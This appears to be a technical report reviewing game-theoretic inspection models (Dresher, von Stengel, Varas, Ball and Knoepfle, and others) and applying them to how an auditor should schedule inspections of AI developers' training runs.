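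Conitzer's game shows why zero-sum and team games are special. The auditor would always withdraw the licence if the game were zero-sum, because it would gain 100, and never if it were a team game, because it would lose 100. Either way, it would have no reason to consider what the developer had done. The past matters in the original game because withdrawal hurts the developer without affecting the auditor's payoff, so the auditor can use it as a punishment. Real inspection regimes are more like the original game, because a fine or a lost contract hurts the developer, but an auditor that only wants compliance gains nothing by imposing either penalty.

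In *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) study games in which the follower's best action never depends on what it expects to earn later. They prove that this happens if and only if the follower's discount factor is 0 or its actions don't affect the next state. In these games, one stationary policy is at least as good as every other stationary policy from every state, and successive approximation finds it.

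That theorem compares stationary policies only with each other. Conitzer's game satisfies its conditions, because the states follow in the same order whatever the developer does. A best stationary policy therefore exists in that game, but it does worse by 100 than the policy that reacts to skipped tests. If the developer cares only about the current run, however, no later reward or punishment can influence it. The auditor then has no reason to remember anything outside the state, and a stationary policy is optimal among all policies.

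The other condition matters more for AI audits. If the state consists of the stage of the run and the number of inspections left, the developer cannot change it by complying or violating. Under a stationary policy, even a patient developer therefore treats each stage as if it were the only one, and the auditor must inspect with probability at least 1/(1 + c) at every stage where it wants to deter violations. To deter them with a lower probability of inspection, the auditor needs a history-dependent policy under which a developer that violates can lose its good standing or promised leniency.

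### The cost of finding the best policy

A developer facing a stationary policy has to solve a Markov decision process, which standard methods do quickly. The auditor's problem is much harder, because a small change in its policy can make the developer switch to a completely different plan, and the auditor's payoff may then jump.

Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012) proved in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* that finding the leader's best policy is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method for every such game would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, for which none are known. The result holds whether the policy is stationary, can depend on a fixed number of past periods, or can depend on the whole history.

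Letchford and colleagues' proof for stationary policies uses logic puzzles in which one must choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every statement in a list is true. The leader meets the same variable by several routes and has to give the same answer each time, because it cannot remember which route it took. Solving the game is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. A leader with unlimited memory could give a different answer on each route, so for that case they used a different proof, based on the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

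The knapsack version can be read as an auditor choosing which requirements to impose on a developer. Each requirement has some safety value and some cost to the developer, which can leave the regime at a fixed cost. The auditor wants the most valuable set of requirements whose total cost does not drive the developer away. With many requirements of different costs, choosing that set is a knapsack problem, even if the auditor remembers everything.

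The problem is easier when the leader can send signals during play. Letchford and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm to approximate the best policy with unlimited memory in this case. Signals can also increase the leader's payoff. In one of their games, the follower can take a payoff of 1 and leave, or continue to a second state where the leader chooses between two actions. Without signals, the leader earns nothing. If the leader promises to choose by tossing a nearly fair coin, and to tell the follower the result after the follower continues, the follower expects slightly more than 1 from continuing. It therefore continues, and the leader earns almost 1. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) gives an efficient approximate method for games in which players take turns and can receive such signals.

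Dibangoye and colleagues address the problem without signals. They work forwards from the first period rather than backwards from the last, because the follower's first action may depend on the leader's last. For each way the leader's policy could begin, they list the situations that each possible follower response could have led to, along with the payoffs both players have collected so far. This list, which they call a *credible set*, changes predictably when the leader adds a rule for the next period. Once the policy is complete, the algorithm finds the entry that is best for the follower, and that entry determines the leader's payoff.

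Using credible sets as states again gives the leader a one-player planning problem, and Dibangoye and colleagues prove that solving it also solves the original game. They also prove that the problem is still NP-hard, even when the leader doesn't randomise or use memory. Their algorithm therefore keeps only a sample of the credible sets, and they bound the resulting error.

The new algorithm's advantage over backward reasoning is clear in the *centipede game*, where two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot of money grow or end the game by taking the larger share. A leader that reasons backwards takes its share at once and earns 1. With a horizon of six periods, the new algorithm finds a policy worth 4.67. Memory adds little in this game. With ten periods, a leader restricted to the current state earns 8.67, compared with 9 for a leader with memory. The game reaches a late state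 only if both players have let the pot grow, so the leader can infer from the current state most of what it would want to remember.

*Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shapley's result depends on both players having the same discount factor. In one example, the payoffs in each period are zero-sum, but the leader's discount factor is 0.9 and the follower's is two thirds. A coin toss decides whether the follower goes straight to a toll gate or first reaches a fork. At the fork, the follower can quit with nothing, or take 1 from the leader and go on to the gate. At the gate, the leader decides whether to charge the follower 1 in every later period.

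A follower that arrives directly has no choice, so the leader should always charge it. A follower at the fork would quit if it expected certain payment, so the leader should charge it with probability three quarters, just low enough to keep it in the game. This policy is worth 6.33 to the leader, compared with at most 5.32 if it had to use the same probability in both cases. Both players accept the exchange because the patient leader values the later payments more than the impatient follower does.

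Here the leader needs only to count periods to tell the cases apart, because the follower reaches the gate in the second period if it comes directly and in the third if it comes by the fork. Bahmani and colleagues use the term *counting strategies* for policies that depend only on the state and the number of periods so far. These policies are time-dependent, and finding the best one is still NP-hard.

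The problem becomes easier if the leader can pay the follower to accept a plan. Bahmani and colleagues prove that one payment at the start is enough, and that the best plan then depends on the period number for a while and is stationary from then on. Early on, the leader makes concessions that the follower values highly, because this reduces the payment it must offer. The follower is impatient, so it gives less weight to later concessions, and eventually they don't reduce the payment enough to justify what the leader gives up.

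The counting phase can last longer when the discount factors are closer together. Suppose that, before discounting, the follower gains 100 times as much from the best available concession as the leader loses. The phase then lasts at most 12 periods with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, but up to 49 with 0.55 and 0.50. With discount factors of 0.55 and 0.50, the algorithm did not finish within ten minutes on two of the larger test games.

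An auditor should be cautious about using this result because the follower can accept or reject the whole plan only before the first move, and must then keep to it. A developer that could be relied on to honour such a contract would hardly need inspections. In this report's game, the developer can break its commitment at any stage if it benefits from doing so.

### Why patrols use stationary policies anyway

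Vorobeychik and Singh continued to compute stationary policies after withdrawing their theorem. They did so because an unrestricted policy for an endless game may have no finite description, which would make it impossible to store or announce. Even over four periods, each player in Dibangoye and colleagues' patrolling game has 5²⁷⁹³¹ deterministic policies.

Patrols also lose little by being stationary. In Vorobeychik and Singh's example, one boat guards five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor. The state is the boat's position. The attacker sees it, knows the odds of each next move, and can wait or attack. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses, so with equal discount factors the game falls under Shapley's result. An attack also ends the game, so the defender never faces an attacker it could punish for earlier conduct. When Dibangoye and colleagues tested a patrolling game,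 policies with and without memory did equally well, but with six periods the policies with memory took 66 seconds to compute and those without took 4.

Most of the research behind the airport, air-marshal and Coast Guard systems doesn't address whether an optimal policy must be non-stationary. Letchford and colleagues point out that it mostly uses games in which neither side learns anything about the other's actions until the end. The defender therefore has no findings to react to, so drawing each day's schedule from the same probabilities is a natural choice.

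An AI auditor has less reason to restrict itself to stationary policies, because a skipped test does not end the game, the same developer comes back with another run, and a penalty can hurt the developer without helping the auditor. The best policy is still hard to compute, but the auditor can benefit from using history without finding it. Recording only whether the auditor has ever caught the developer would at most double the number of states. For the ten-stage run with three inspections, the auditor would have to publish 60 probabilities rather than 30.

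## What changes when a run ends and inspections are limited?

A training run ends, and an auditor may have only a few inspections to use before it does. In an endless series of runs, an auditor with enough inspections could deter every violation by always inspecting with the same probability. When inspections are limited, each one leaves fewer for the rest of the run, and a developer that can count them knows how many are left.

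Dresher modelled this problem for arms control. His game has n periods and a smaller number of inspections, m. A period can be any occasion for a violation, such as a stage of a training run. The developer may violate at most once. It learns of each inspection as it happens, but must decide whether to violate in a period before knowing whether the auditor will inspect.

Let w(n, m) be what the developer expects to gain when n periods and m inspections are left and it hasn't yet violated. If no inspections are left, it can violate safely, so w(n, 0) = 1. If the auditor has an inspection for every remaining period, the developer complies and w(n, m) = 0. In all other cases the auditor chooses an inspection probability p for the present period, and the developer picks the better of two options:

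w(n, m) = min over p of max { 1 − p(1 + c), p·w(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p)·w(n − 1, m) }

The developer can violate now, or comply now and wait for a later chance to violate. Raising p, the probability of an inspection now, makes violating now less attractive, but it makes waiting more attractive because the auditor is more likely to use up an inspection. The auditor does best with the p that makes the two options equally good for the developer.

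### Three periods and one inspection

Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and the penalty equals the gain, so c = 1. The solution works backward from the last period. If the inspection is still unused then, the auditor is certain to use it and the developer complies.

Suppose two periods are left and the auditor uses the inspection now with probability p. The developer's expected payoff from violating now is 1 − 2p. Its expected payoff from waiting is p, because it gains 1 if the auditor uses the inspection now and nothing otherwise. The two payoffs are equal when p is one third, and each is then one third.

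With three periods left, violating is again worth 1 − 2p to the developer, while waiting is worth p + (1 − p)/3. These are equal when p = 1/4. The auditor therefore inspects with probability 1/4 in the first period, 1/3 in the second and 1 in the third, stopping once it has used the inspection. The developer's expected payoff at the start is 0.50.

An auditor that had to use the same inspection probability in every period would do worse. Its best choice would be 1/3, which minimizes the most the developer can expect to gain. The developer's best response is to comply in the first two periods and wait for an inspection. The inspection comes in those periods with probability 5/9, and the developer then violates safely. Otherwise it violates in the last period, where the chance of inspection is 1/3 and its expected gain is also 1/3. Its total expected gain is 5/9 + 4/27 = 19/27, or about 0.70.

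An auditor that loses 1 for every violation, caught or not, would prefer a constant inspection probability of 1/2, because a lower one would give the developer an incentive to violate in the last period.

| Inspection probability while the inspection is unused | Developer's expected gain | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, then 1/3, then 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1/3 in every period | 0.70 | 100% |
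| 1/2 in every period | 0.75 | 75% |

The rising probabilities are the best choice for this auditor too. The developer can get a payoff of at least 0.50 against any policy, and a violation never gives it more than 1, so it must violate at least half the time.

### Why the probability rises

The first two probabilities are below the deterrence threshold for a single run, which is one half when c = 1. The developer still complies because it has something to lose. This is easiest to see in a version of the game that von Stengel analysed, in which the developer may violate in every period until the auditor catches it. He interprets the end of the game as the start of much tighter surveillance. Dresher had worked out the developer's expected gain for a single violation and for as many as possible, but not the inspection probabilities. Von Stengel proved that the inspection probabilities are the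 same however many violations the developer intends.

In this version, a developer that passes the inspection can violate freely in every remaining period, so its good standing is worth 2 if it passes in the first period, 1 in the second and 0 in the third. Without discounting, the formula for good standing gives a threshold of 1/(1 + c + V), which is 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 for these values. The inspection probability has to rise because a developer has less to lose as the end approaches. In the last period, the auditor inspects with a probability above the threshold of 1/2 only because it has no reason to save the inspection.

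An unused inspection deters violations because the auditor might still visit. Once the auditor has used it, no further visit is possible, and the developer violates in every remaining period. The auditor must therefore balance the risk of visiting too early against the risk that the developer violates before the visit. It visits in the first period with probability 25%, in the second with 25% and in the third with 50%. A larger penalty c lets the auditor wait longer. If c is 3, the probabilities are 17%, 17% and 67%, and the chance of a violation falls from one half to one third.

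The result changes if a caught developer pays its fine and carries on. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, studied a smuggler who can act on every day of a fixed period and keeps playing after each capture. They proved that the inspector should inspect with the same probability every day until the inspections run out, however many days or inspections remain. In this report's terms, that probability is the single-run threshold, 1/(1 + c). With twenty days, a single inspection and c = 1, the inspector inspects on the first day with probability one half.

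With a limited supply of inspections, the inspection probability therefore rises only if the developer also stands to lose future gains when caught. That threat helps the auditor by reducing violations. With three periods and one inspection, the developer commits 1.25 violations on average if it can continue after being caught, and 0.75 if it can't.

With more than one inspection, the inspection probability also falls after each visit. For the run of ten stages with three inspections, again with c = 1, von Stengel's formula gives a probability of 26% for the first stage. The probability for the second stage is 28% if the auditor didn't visit in the first, and 20% if it did.

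The policy is still stationary if the state is defined as the number of periods left and the number of inspections left. The number of periods left falls every time, so no state occurs twice and the state already contains the date. In this game, the auditor gains nothing by using any other fact about the past, so the 30 probabilities for the ten-stage run are an optimal policy among all policies, including those that depend on the full record.

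### The effect of a known end date

Suppose nobody knows when the run will end, and each period has a one-in-ten chance of being the last. A developer that passes the only inspection can expect nine more periods to commit violations without being inspected, however long the run has already lasted. With c = 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1 + 9), or 1/11, in every period. The auditor inspects with this constant probability until it has used its one inspection, so the rise in the earlier example comes from the known end date.

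A guaranteed check at the end has the opposite effect on late inspections. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) considers a plant where a full inventory at the end of the year uncovers any violation begun earlier. The inspector has one extra visit during the year and wants to minimize the time between a violation and its discovery. The violator wants that time to be long and chooses in advance when to start the violation.

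If the extra visit can fall on any of twelve dates four weeks apart, the first date has a probability of 1/12, the second 1/11, the third 1/10, and so on up to about 18% for the eighth date, in week 32. The inspector never makes the visit after that, because the inventory would soon uncover the violation anyway. With many possible dates, this cut-off falls about 63% of the way through the year. If an auditor checked a complete, reliable record of the whole run before the model's release, it could likewise use its other inspections earlier. Without such a record, the last stages need the most protection.

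### What the auditor gains by committing

Dresher's game is zero-sum, so announcing the policy doesn't change the inspector's expected payoff. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) drops the zero-sum assumption and lets the inspector announce its inspection probabilities in advance. The inspector is the natural side to commit first because the other side has already promised to comply and can't openly threaten to violate. Von Stengel calls this "inspector leadership".

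In von Stengel's version, the auditor also loses something when it catches a violation, though less than when a violation goes undetected. Suppose it loses half as much, and again take three periods, one inspection, c = 1 and a single intended violation. Without commitment, both sides randomise. The auditor inspects with the same probabilities as before, 1/4, 1/3 and 1. The developer violates in the first period with probability 0.4. If it complied and the inspection is still unused, it violates in the second period with probability 2/3. There is a 90% chance of a violation and a 20% chance that the auditor catches one, so the auditor expects to lose 0.7 from undetected violations and 0.1 from caught ones, or 0.8 in total.

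With commitment, the auditor announces the same probabilities, but the developer complies until the inspection has been used. It violates only if the inspection comes before the last period, which happens half the time. The auditor never catches a violation and expects to lose 0.5. The developer expects to gain 0.5 with or without commitment, so commitment helps the auditor without hurting the developer. For the ten-stage run with three inspections, commitment lowers the auditor's expected loss from 0.84 to 0.48.

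The inspection probabilities are the same with and without commitment because in both cases they make the developer indifferent. Without commitment, the auditor needs this indifference because the developer would otherwise choose one action for certain, and the auditor would then want to change its own. With commitment, the usual tie-breaking assumption is that an indifferent developer complies, though any safety margin must use some of the same limited supply of inspections.

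Commitment matters here because inspecting a compliant developer finds nothing and leaves the developer free to violate afterward. An auditor that expected compliance and could change its plan would therefore save the inspection until the end.

Even an auditor that commits to an inspection policy only postpones violations. A developer that intends several carries them out one after another once the last inspection is over. In von Stengel's model, each successful violation can bring a different reward. For example, the last of several thefts may give a thief enough nuclear material for a bomb. Later violations may then do much more harm than earlier ones, which is a concern for an auditor of training runs if the final stages are the most dangerous.

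### If the developer cannot see the visits

A developer that can't see visits never knows when it is safe to violate. With three periods and one inspection, the auditor can pick the period uniformly at random. A violation in any period is then worth 1 − 2/3, so the developer expects 0.33 rather than 0.50. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) solves the same problem for an inspector who divides a budget among several sites when the other side can violate at no more than one. Its formula also gives one third for this case, and full compliance once the budget exceeds 1.5 inspections for three sites.

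Hiding inspections from the developer reduces its gain but may make it violate more often. With a single unseen inspection, some period has an inspection probability of one third or less, so violating in that period has a positive expected gain and the developer always violates. If the developer can see the inspection, it prefers to wait until afterward to violate, and half the time the inspection comes too late for that. An auditor that wants to prevent violations, rather than to reduce the developer's gain, should therefore let the developer see inspections.

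With two inspections for three periods, hiding them from the developer is better. The auditor can then inspect each period with probability 2/3, which is above the threshold, so a developer that can't see the inspections complies throughout. A developer that can see them violates with probability 1/7, the chance that both inspections come in the first two periods, leaving the third uninspected.

Seeing the visits also helps a violator when an inventory is guaranteed at the end of the year. With one extra visit on any of the twelve dates, a violation goes undetected for about 20 weeks on average if the violator must choose its starting date in advance. Avenhaus and Krieger show that this rises to 26 weeks if the violator can wait and react to the visit.

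Developers may also learn about visits from each other. *A sequential Stackelberg game for dynamic inspection problems* (Guzmán, Riffo et al., 2022) models an inspector who can visit only a few members of a group, each at most once, while the members tell each other about every visit. The paper compares an order of visits fixed at the start with one that depends on earlier visits.

### If the number of inspections is not capped

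An auditor with no cap on inspections can go back to inspecting each period independently with probability 1/(1 + c), and the known end date no longer matters. With three periods and c = 1, this requires an average of 1.5 inspections per run, though any single run may have between zero and three.

Inspections may still be costly. In that case, *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) recommends that a fully committed monitor either monitor just above the threshold or never monitor, whichever is cheaper. When c = 1 and the developer can violate in every period, deterring one violation takes half an inspection on average. Inspecting is then worthwhile if an inspection costs less than twice the harm done by a violation.

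Many of the difficulties in Dresher's game come from giving each run its own fixed allowance of inspections. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead specify an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomisation device to schedule them. An auditor with 100 three-period runs would need 150 inspections on average to inspect each period with probability one half. Because the random differences between runs largely cancel out, a shared capacity of 170 would be enough about 99% of the time. The auditor could then almost always use a constant probability, whereas a strict allowance of one inspection per run would leave each developer with a 50% chance of a safe violation.

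## Should the developer be able to predict inspection dates?

An auditor can inspect with a constant probability, which gives the developer no warning, or it can publish its dates in advance. The annual visit described at the start did badly because each inspection found only violations in the run it covered. If an inspection also finds past violations, a visit announced for December can deter violations in March. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists periodic, event-based and unannounced visits among the options for evaluators who work inside an AI developer's offices.

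Economists have studied the choice between fixed and random inspection dates mostly in models where the auditor can inspect as often as it likes but pays for each inspection. The auditor looks for the cheapest schedule that keeps the developer compliant.

### If inspections catch only current violations

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared students facing an exam to drivers deciding whether to speed. A driver's decision on each stretch of road depends only on the chance of meeting police there. To stop speeding on the whole road with as few officers as possible, the police should give every stretch the same chance of a check, just high enough to deter. For an auditor, each quarterly run is like a stretch of road, so the result is again a constant inspection probability of 1/(1 + c).

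The advice changes if the auditor cannot inspect every run with that probability. If the threshold is one quarter and the auditor can make only one inspection every two years, it could inspect each quarterly run with probability one eighth, but the developer would then violate on every run. The auditor does better by announcing that it will inspect each of the first two runs of the year with probability one quarter and never inspect the other two, which deters violations on the first two. Lazear similarly advises schools to tell students who find learning hard exactly what the exam requires, because a small chance of a question on any topic would not make them study every topic.

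### If the evidence fades

Varas and colleagues studied inspections that reveal the lasting effects of past care. Applied to AI, their model has a developer whose safety systems are either sound or faulty. Their condition can change at random moments, which arrive at an average rate λ. Each time, the chance that the new condition is sound depends on how much care the developer is taking then. An inspection reveals the current condition to everyone. The developer's income is proportional to its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the chance that its systems are sound, and there are no fines.

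Care taken today pays off only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. Let r be the *discount rate*, the continuous-time counterpart of the discount factor. (A rate of 0.1 per quarter corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9.) If the next inspection is a time T away, care taken now is worth only e^(−(r + λ)T) times as much as care taken just before an inspection. The r is there because the reward comes later, and the λ because the systems may change again before the auditor arrives. Varas and colleagues prove that the developer takes full care if and only if the expected value of this factor is always at least

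q = k(r + λ)/λ

where k is the cost of care.

Suppose r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.5, with time in quarters, so that q = 0.55. With fixed dates, the factor is lowest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away, so the auditor must inspect at least every 7.1 weeks to keep it at or above 0.55. With a constant hazard rate m, the expected factor is m/(m + r + λ) at every moment. It reaches 0.55 when m is 1.34 per quarter, or one inspection every 9.7 weeks on average. The random policy therefore keeps the developer at full care with 27% fewer inspections.

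Fixed dates are wasteful here because they give the developer more incentive than it needs for most of the interval. A week before an announced visit, for example, the factor is 0.92, whereas under the constant hazard rate it is always 0.55. Varas and colleagues prove that no other policy is cheaper when the auditor cares only about incentives.

### Inspecting to learn

An auditor may also want to know the condition of the systems for its own sake, perhaps to stop the use of a faulty one. Inspecting at a constant hazard rate is a poor way to gather this information, because the auditor sometimes returns only a few days after its last visit.

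Suppose that with full care the systems are sound half the time in the long run. After an inspection finds them sound, the chance that they are still sound is 96% a week later, 68% a quarter later and 51% a year later. The auditor's uncertainty is small at first, grows quickly and then levels off. If the developer would take full care anyway, the auditor should wait until it is uncertain enough to justify the cost of an inspection, and then inspect with certainty. Its uncertainty grows in the same way after every sound result, so it always waits the same amount of time. The best policy therefore uses fixed dates, although the wait after a faulty result may differ.

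If the auditor wants both incentives and information, the best policy may be to leave the developer alone for a fixed interval and then inspect with some positive probability. If the auditor doesn't inspect at that point, it inspects at a constant hazard rate until an inspection occurs. The cycle restarts after each inspection. Fixed dates are the special case in which the auditor always inspects at the end of the interval, and a constant hazard rate throughout is the special case in which the interval has length zero.

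Varas and colleagues give a numerical example with the same r, λ and k, in which soundness is a matter of degree and the auditor dislikes uncertainty. The best inspection-free interval is 0.16 quarters, or about two weeks. By their formulas, the auditor then inspects with probability 24%, and after that at a hazard rate of about 10% a week. Without the one-off 24% chance, a developer that had just passed an inspection would expect the next one to be too far off to justify taking care. Inspections come only slightly more often with the interval than without it, every 9.5 weeks on average rather than every 9.7.

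Fixed dates are best if inspections are cheap, because the auditor will then gather information so often that the developer has no reason to slacken. Random dates are best if care is expensive, because incentives then matter more. They are also best if the condition of the systems changes very quickly, since the developer could otherwise neglect the systems and repair them just before an announced visit. Varas and colleagues expect that fines would favour fixed dates, because a developer that already fears a fine needs less additional incentive.

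The best policy can depend on the last result as well as on time. Varas and colleagues mention that British inspectors return to inadequate schools after two years and to outstanding ones after five. Their model produces such a difference if information about poor performers is especially valuable.

### If violations change how long the project lasts

In that model, a lapse soon after one inspection may leave no trace by the next. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) assumes instead that evidence lasts. The developer works on a project that ends in either a public success or a public failure. While the developer complies, success arrives at rate g. While it violates, success is impossible and failure arrives at rate b. Until the project ends, the developer earns u₁ per quarter when it complies and u₀ when it violates. If the auditor finds evidence of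 a violation, it ends the project and the developer earns nothing more.

The chance of passing an inspection depends on the total time s that the developer has spent in violation:

probability of passing = e^(−ds)

The number d measures how quickly violations leave evidence. Ball and Knoepfle begin with perfect inspections, where d is infinite and any past violation, however short, leads to a failed inspection.

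A payoff at time t counts only if the project is still running, so the players discount it for delay and also for the chance that the project has already ended. The *effective discount factor* is

D(t) = e^(−rt − g × time complying − b × time violating)

For a developer that always complies, this is e^(−(r + g)t), and for one that always violates, it is e^(−(r + b)t). The auditor expects compliance, so it uses the first expression to calculate the cost of a future inspection. A developer considering violations uses the second to calculate what the inspection would cost it.

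With perfect inspections, a developer that has violated once will fail the next inspection whatever it does, so if violating yields more per quarter, it has no reason to stop. The auditor therefore only has to make complying worth at least as much as violating until the next inspection. Complying until the project ends is worth u₁/(r + g). Violating until an inspection at a known time T is worth u₀(1 − e^(−(r + b)T))/(r + b), and violating until an inspection that arrives at a constant hazard rate h is worth u₀/(r + b + h).

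Suppose the developer earns 1 per quarter by complying and 2 by violating, and r is 0.1. If there are no successes or failures, complying is worth 10. Violating until the next visit is also worth 10 if the visit is known to be 6.9 quarters away, or if it has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per quarter. For this case and two others, the table gives the policy of each kind with the lowest expected number of inspections. Later inspections are discounted, and there are none after the project ends.

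| Project | Fixed interval (quarters) | Constant hazard rate (per quarter) | Cost with fixed dates | Cost with random dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successes or failures | 6.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compliance brings success at rate 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| Violation brings failure at rate 0.05 | 9.2 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Random dates cost 25% more than fixed ones in the second case and 24% less in the third. Ball and Knoepfle prove that, in general, periodic inspections are optimal if compliance speeds up success more than it delays failure, and random inspections at a constant hazard rate are optimal if it delays failure more. The difference in cost between the two policies can be arbitrarily large.

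This is because violations prolong the project. In the second case, a compliant developer has about an 80% chance of success within a year, so the auditor will probably never have to make a visit planned for a year from now. The expected discounted cost of that visit is only 0.14, compared with 1 for an immediate one. A violating developer never succeeds, so its project will still be running when the auditor comes, and the later visit costs it 67% as much as an immediate one would. Immediate visits therefore cost the auditor more for the deterrence they provide. A constant hazard rate produces some very early visits, and the savings from the late ones don't make up for their extra cost.

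In the third case, a compliant developer's project never ends, so a visit planned for a year from now costs the auditor 0.67. But a violating developer's project may fail before then, so the visit deters only 55% as much as an immediate one. Early visits now deter more for the same cost. If the developer had to commit at the start to complying or violating, the auditor would do best to inspect either very soon or very late. However, a developer that got through the early period without a visit would know it could safely violate for a long time. The constant hazard rate avoids this by keeping the developer indifferent between complying and violating at every moment.

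When there are no successes or failures, the two policies cost the same. Ball and Knoepfle therefore suggest that the advantage of random inspections in earlier models came from those models' assumptions about what an inspection could reveal. That seems right for Varas and colleagues' model, where the auditor discounts the cost of a later inspection at rate r, while the developer discounts its effect at the higher rate r + λ because evidence fades. In Ball and Knoepfle's model with perfect inspections, the auditor's rate is r + g and the developer's is r + b. In both models, random dates are cheaper if the developer's rate is higher than the auditor's, and fixed dates are cheaper if it is lower.

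The same comparison applies if one side is more patient than the other. Varas and colleagues show that an auditor whose own discount rate is above r + λ should use fixed dates even if it cares only about incentives. An AI developer racing its competitors is probably less patient than its auditor, which favours random dates.

Ball and Knoepfle illustrate the two cases with existing practice. Venture capital investors often release money in stages, after checking on pre-announced dates that the entrepreneur has spent the previous instalment properly. US workplace-safety inspections, which aim to prevent accidents, usually come without notice, as the law requires. A training run resembles both cases, since it aims at a better model but may also cause harm.

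The auditor in this model needs only limited power to commit. After each passed inspection, the auditor's problem is the same as at the start, so it would choose the same policy if it could commit only to the timing of the next inspection and to ending the project after a failed one. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies enforcement that an ongoing relationship must sustain.

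### If inspections can miss violations

When inspections are imperfect, the auditor has a reason to space them out. A developer that has just passed will probably pass again a week later, even if it violated the rules all week, because a week of violations leaves little new evidence. Periodic inspections are therefore still optimal when compliance mainly speeds up success, or when it delays failure only slightly more than it speeds up success.

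If the effect on failure is large enough, the best policy has the same three parts as in Varas and colleagues' model: an interval without inspections, then a one-off chance of an inspection, and then a constant hazard rate. The reason is different, because this auditor has no interest in information for its own sake and waits only because an early test would be weak. The interval lasts

(1/d) × ln(1 + d/(b − g))

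In the example with a failure rate of 0.05, suppose d is 1, so that a quarter spent in violation leaves evidence with probability 63%. The auditor waits 3.0 quarters, inspects with probability 16%, and then inspects at a hazard rate of 0.06 per quarter. The waiting interval is shorter if violations leave evidence more quickly, and it disappears as inspections become perfect. If violations leave evidence much more slowly, at d = 0.15, the formula gives an interval of 9.2 quarters, which is too long to deter them, and fixed dates are again the cheapest policy.

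These results assume that the developer cannot remove evidence of its violations. Ball and Knoepfle also consider the case where this evidence disappears at some rate while the developer complies. A low rate changes little if violations leave evidence quickly. With a high rate, the developer can violate for most of the interval and comply just before an announced visit, so random inspections become optimal. There is some evidence of similar behavior in practice. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that US nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches. An auditor that wants to use fixed dates should therefore first make sure that the developer cannot alter or delete its records.

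### If there is only one review

A project of fixed length may allow only one review before it ends. Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask in *Midterm Review* when an employer should hold it. Because the worker's pay is capped, the employer also uses the rest of the project as a reward or punishment. Depending on the result, it may dismiss the worker without pay, set a hard or an easy standard for the second half, or pay the maximum at once and require no more work.

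The employer sees only the worker's output, which is a noisy sign of effort. Over a time t, full effort raises expected output by t, while the standard deviation of the noise is √t. The employer can therefore distinguish effort from idleness only half as sharply at a review a quarter of the way through as at one at the end. Waiting improves the evidence but leaves less of the project to use as a reward. A very early review does more harm than good. If the maximum payment is large, the employer should wait until the end, but if it is barely enough to motivate the worker, a review partway through is better.

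A midway review can make full effort possible when no payment at the end would be enough. Cetemen and colleagues also show that a random review date can be better than a fixed one. A later review gives better evidence but leaves less time for rewards, and a random date eases this conflict. An auditor that cannot raise its fines faces a similar choice if it can make the rest of a run easier or harder for the developer.

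### If the auditor also chooses how reliable its checks are

All these models take the quality of an inspection as given. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022) instead lets an employer choose both how often it receives a signal about a worker's effort and how reliable the signal is. Each signal concerns only present effort, so the employer has no reason to wait for evidence to build up.

In an auditor's terms, the signal is an alarm. It goes off at rate f if the developer complies, and at the higher rate fL if it violates. The *likelihood ratio* L measures precision. When L is 1 the alarm carries no information, and when L is very large nearly every alarm is justified. The auditor pays more for alarms that are more precise or more frequent. Wong proves that if the auditor wants compliance throughout, its best policy is to end the relationship at the first alarm. Let V be what the developer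 expects to earn from staying, and k what it saves per quarter by violating. The developer complies if

f(L − 1)V ≥ k

Suppose k is 1. When V is 5, a violation must raise the alarm rate by 0.2 per quarter, which the auditor could achieve with f = 0.1 and L = 3. When V is 10, an increase of 0.1 is enough, which the auditor could achieve with f = 0.02 and L = 6. A compliant developer's chance of losing everything to a false alarm is about 10% per quarter in the first case and about 2% in the second.

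Wong shows that V should rise for as long as no alarm goes off. The auditor starts with frequent, unreliable alarms and promises the developer a safer position later to compensate for the early risk. Once the developer has more to lose, the auditor can deter violations with fewer alarms. The auditor also makes the alarms more precise, because each one now has a larger effect on the developer's prospects. Wong argues that large swings in those prospects give the developer more information about where it stands, and so more ways to adapt its violations that the auditor has to prevent. The frequency of alarms falls so quickly that a compliant developer has a positive chance of never facing one.

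This policy changes over time even though there is no end date and no limit on the number of checks. Until the first alarm, it depends only on how long the relationship has lasted. It becomes stationary if the state includes V, as with Solan and Zhao's tokens. According to Cetemen and colleagues, the optimal policy in Wong's 2026 version also changes over time and is a series of pass/fail tests.

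If the employer is free to let a worker shirk, Wong's best schemes begin with a trial period and can end in tenure, after which the worker may shirk permanently. An auditor who did the same would reward a developer's past compliance with permission to violate the rules, an extreme version of the leniency in the schemes for two developers.

### Which policy suits which assumptions?

In the table, the state includes neither the date nor the time since the last inspection.

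| Assumptions | Best policy | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections catch only current violations, and the auditor can afford the threshold on every run (Lazear) | The same probability on every run | Stationary |
| As above, but the auditor cannot afford the threshold on every run (Lazear) | Inspections concentrated on announced runs | Time-dependent |
| Evidence fades, and the auditor wants only incentives (Varas and colleagues) | Constant hazard rate | Stationary |
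| The auditor wants only information (Varas and colleagues) | Fixed dates | Time-dependent |
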